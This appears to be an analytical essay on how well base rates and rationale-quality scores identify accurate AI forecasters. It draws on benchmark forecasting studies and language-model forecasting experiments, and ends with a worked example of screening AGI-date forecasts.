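Base rates and cautious extrapolation have a poor record on AI benchmarks. In 2021, machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected a MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that true performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

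The two reviews differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. The other review reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margins and kept underestimating progress in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had improved.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. He knew the field well and had seen the previous year's forecasts fail. Detailed knowledge of AI was compatible with good calibration, at least over one year.

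Base rates fail when the process that produced them changes. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Brazilian politics. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill during 2025 without holding it. A language model relied on this pattern and gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. Its rationale didn't mention that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, which gave politicians a new reason to act. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

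People who expect fast AI progress similarly argue that AI will change how new technology spreads, so the history of electricity or computers will no longer be a good guide. Giving more weight to rationales that use base rates rewards forecasters for knowing this history, but it doesn't show whether the history still applies.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of what AI experts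 believe. Some of the failed predictions may also come true late. Even so, base rates seem to have predicted AI's test scores less well than its effects on work.

They may also become more useful as the horizon gets longer. A trend with a 90% chance of surviving each year has a 73% chance of lasting three years, but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. A forecaster who simply extends today's trend to 2045 is probably overconfident.

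But a trend can also break upwards, so the same calculation counts against someone who is sure that AI will improve slowly for the next twenty years. Over decades, base rates are mostly a reason for wide ranges and only sometimes a reason for late dates. An organiser who wants to discourage overconfidence should look for ranges that are too narrow, both from forecasters who expect fast progress and from those who expect slow progress.

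### Can the text show which AI forecasters are accurate?

Language models now make forecasts as well as score them. Their rationales are a useful test case because researchers can collect thousands, along with the searches and notes behind each one.

Liptay and colleagues tested several models on 1,417 questions about late 2025, mostly on politics, economics and courts. The models could search only a saved collection of web pages, so they couldn't look up the outcomes. The researchers also built a more accurate forecaster, partly by averaging several runs and correcting known biases. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten kinds of reasoning by their prominence in each rationale. The ten kinds came from the checklist the Good Judgment Project used to train its forecasters.

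The table shows how often some of them ranked in the top three:

| | Improved forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| How the forecast could turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Rare but important events | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |

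The improved forecaster focused far more on how it might be wrong. Its use of comparison classes hardly differed from Claude's or Gemini's, which is another reason not to treat base rates as the main sign of quality.

The table doesn't support much more than that. The researchers gave the improved forecaster a fixed structure for its rationales and let the others write freely, so the structure may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.4 discussed possible errors more often than Gemini did, but was less accurate. And because the table compares four forecasters with one another, it can't show whether a given forecaster is more accurate when its rationale discusses possible errors, which someone weighting individual forecasts would need to know.

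Liptay and colleagues also asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of Claude's forecasts, made up of those with the worst scores and those that did worst relative to the improved forecaster. The experts found a significant error of strategic reasoning in only 24. They read carefully and knew which forecasts had gone badly, so a quick score of the text would be unlikely to flag the other 106.

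Sometimes the error is visible only in the notes. Claude gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would start a new national strike, largely because their union's president had threatened one. The strike did not happen. Claude had recorded in its notes that the union would meet again before deciding, but it left this out of its final rationale, so someone who read only the rationale could not have known that Claude had seen this evidence.

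Scores from a language-model judge can be informative and still be too generous. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which tested a model on time-series data, GPT-5.4 rated the reasoning behind right answers at 4.90 out of 5 on average. The reasoning behind wrong answers still averaged 4.43, though it scored lower in all 12 subject areas.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) suggests that a judge should look at how forecasters combine evidence. It had a language model rate AI forecasters' reasoning on five aspects, and human raters gave similar scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were equally good at extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored almost a full point higher (on a scale with a maximum of 4) for combining it. Checking that a rationale's facts are correct may therefore do little to show which forecaster is better.

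### What happens when rationales earn weight?

The forecasters in ACE weren't writing to be scored by GPT-4o. If a panel gave more weight to forecasts with good rationales, its members would have a reason to write whatever scores well, and a language model could do it for them. They could ask it for a case for AGI by 2032 that cites past technologies, answers an objection and mentions how much time is left. Checking whether the forecast matches the rationale, which is the most important marker, wouldn't prevent this, because a model can easily write an explanation to fit any number.

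EQMs are most useful for spotting weak forecasts by the guesses, contradictions and vague claims in their rationales. A language model removes all of these when it tidies up a draft, so weak forecasts would no longer stand out.

Some of the best forecasters are now machines, so rejecting machine-written rationales isn't a good solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test. In the contest covered by *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .935). But a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. Most of those bots can presumably write a fluent rationale, so fluency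 doesn't show which ones forecast well.

It is also unclear whether the best bots would forecast AGI well. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how AI forecasters' performance declines on less traditional questions.

A rationale can also contain the right words without any independent reasoning. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which competes with AI forecasting systems, discusses a *Financial Times* test of one such system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and its rationale listed market prices as its "outside view" anchors. Copying a market price is often a sensible way to forecast, but if ten panelists' tools all copy the same price, giving their rationales extra weight counts one opinion ten times.

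Asking forecasters what they would predict if a stated reason were false helps to find cruxes and also makes rationale-based weights harder to game. A language model can answer this question too, but if the answer is that the prediction wouldn't change, the reason probably didn't affect it.

### A cautious way to use rationales

An organiser who wants to use rationales despite these problems can use them to screen forecasts lightly, then check how much the screening changes the result. Suppose 11 people each give the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist.

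The organiser should decide how many forecasts to drop before reading any of them. Here, the organiser drops the two with the lowest scores, because EQMs are better at finding the worst rationales than at ranking the rest.

Someone then removes every date, probability and conclusion from the rationales, so that the scorer can't simply favour one answer. The marker with the largest weight compares the rationale with the forecast, so the organiser has to leave it out and fit new weights to the ACE data with the probabilities hidden. Another reader can look for contradictions afterwards and ask the forecaster to correct them.

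Even with the dates removed, a rationale can still reveal whether the forecast is early or late. One about power shortages, for example, probably belongs to someone who expects AGI late. To check this, the organiser can ask a few readers to guess from the edited text whether each forecast is early or late. If they are usually right, the scoring isn't really blind.

The organiser then scores each rationale twice, once with all the remaining markers and once without the four that might favour one camp (Inside View, Abstract Reasoning, Causal Reasoning and Speculative Terms). The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10:

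| Forecaster | Year | Score with all markers | Score without the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2031 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 2034 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 2036 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 2040 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2046 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 2052 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 2058 | 8 | 7 |
| I | 2065 | 6 | 6 |
| J | 2080 | 4 | 4 |
| K | 2100 | 5 | 3 |

The screen drops A and C when all the markers are used, and A and K when the four are left out. The organiser can also keep everyone and calculate a weighted median by adding up the scores from the earliest year onwards until the sum passes half the total. With all the markers, the total is 57, and the sum passes 28.5 at G.

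| Method | All markers | Without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Plain median of all 11 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Median after dropping the lowest two | 2052 | 2046 |
| Median weighted by score | 2052 | 2046 |

The six-year difference comes entirely from the disputed markers. Dropping one forecast from each side of the median doesn't change it, so a screen that moves the median has nearly always removed more forecasts from one side than the other. That alone doesn't prove bias, because if the organiser dropped two of the 11 forecasts at random, there would be an 18% chance that both came from the five earliest.

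The organiser therefore has to read the dropped rationales. Perhaps A wrote only that AGI feels close, which is a poor rationale for any date. C may have given a careful account of recent progress and lost points only for not mentioning past technologies. K may have mentioned only past technologies. In that case, the organiser has a good reason to drop A but not C.

The organiser should first report the plain median of 2046, because nobody has shown that rationale weights improve AI forecasts. The organiser should then give the screen's results, 2052 with all the markers and 2046 without the disputed ones, and publish the dropped rationales so that readers can judge them.

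They should also keep asking A, C and K for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for different types of forecaster. These tournaments could also test the screen. If the people it drops are as accurate as everyone else on dozens of such questions, the organiser should stop using it.
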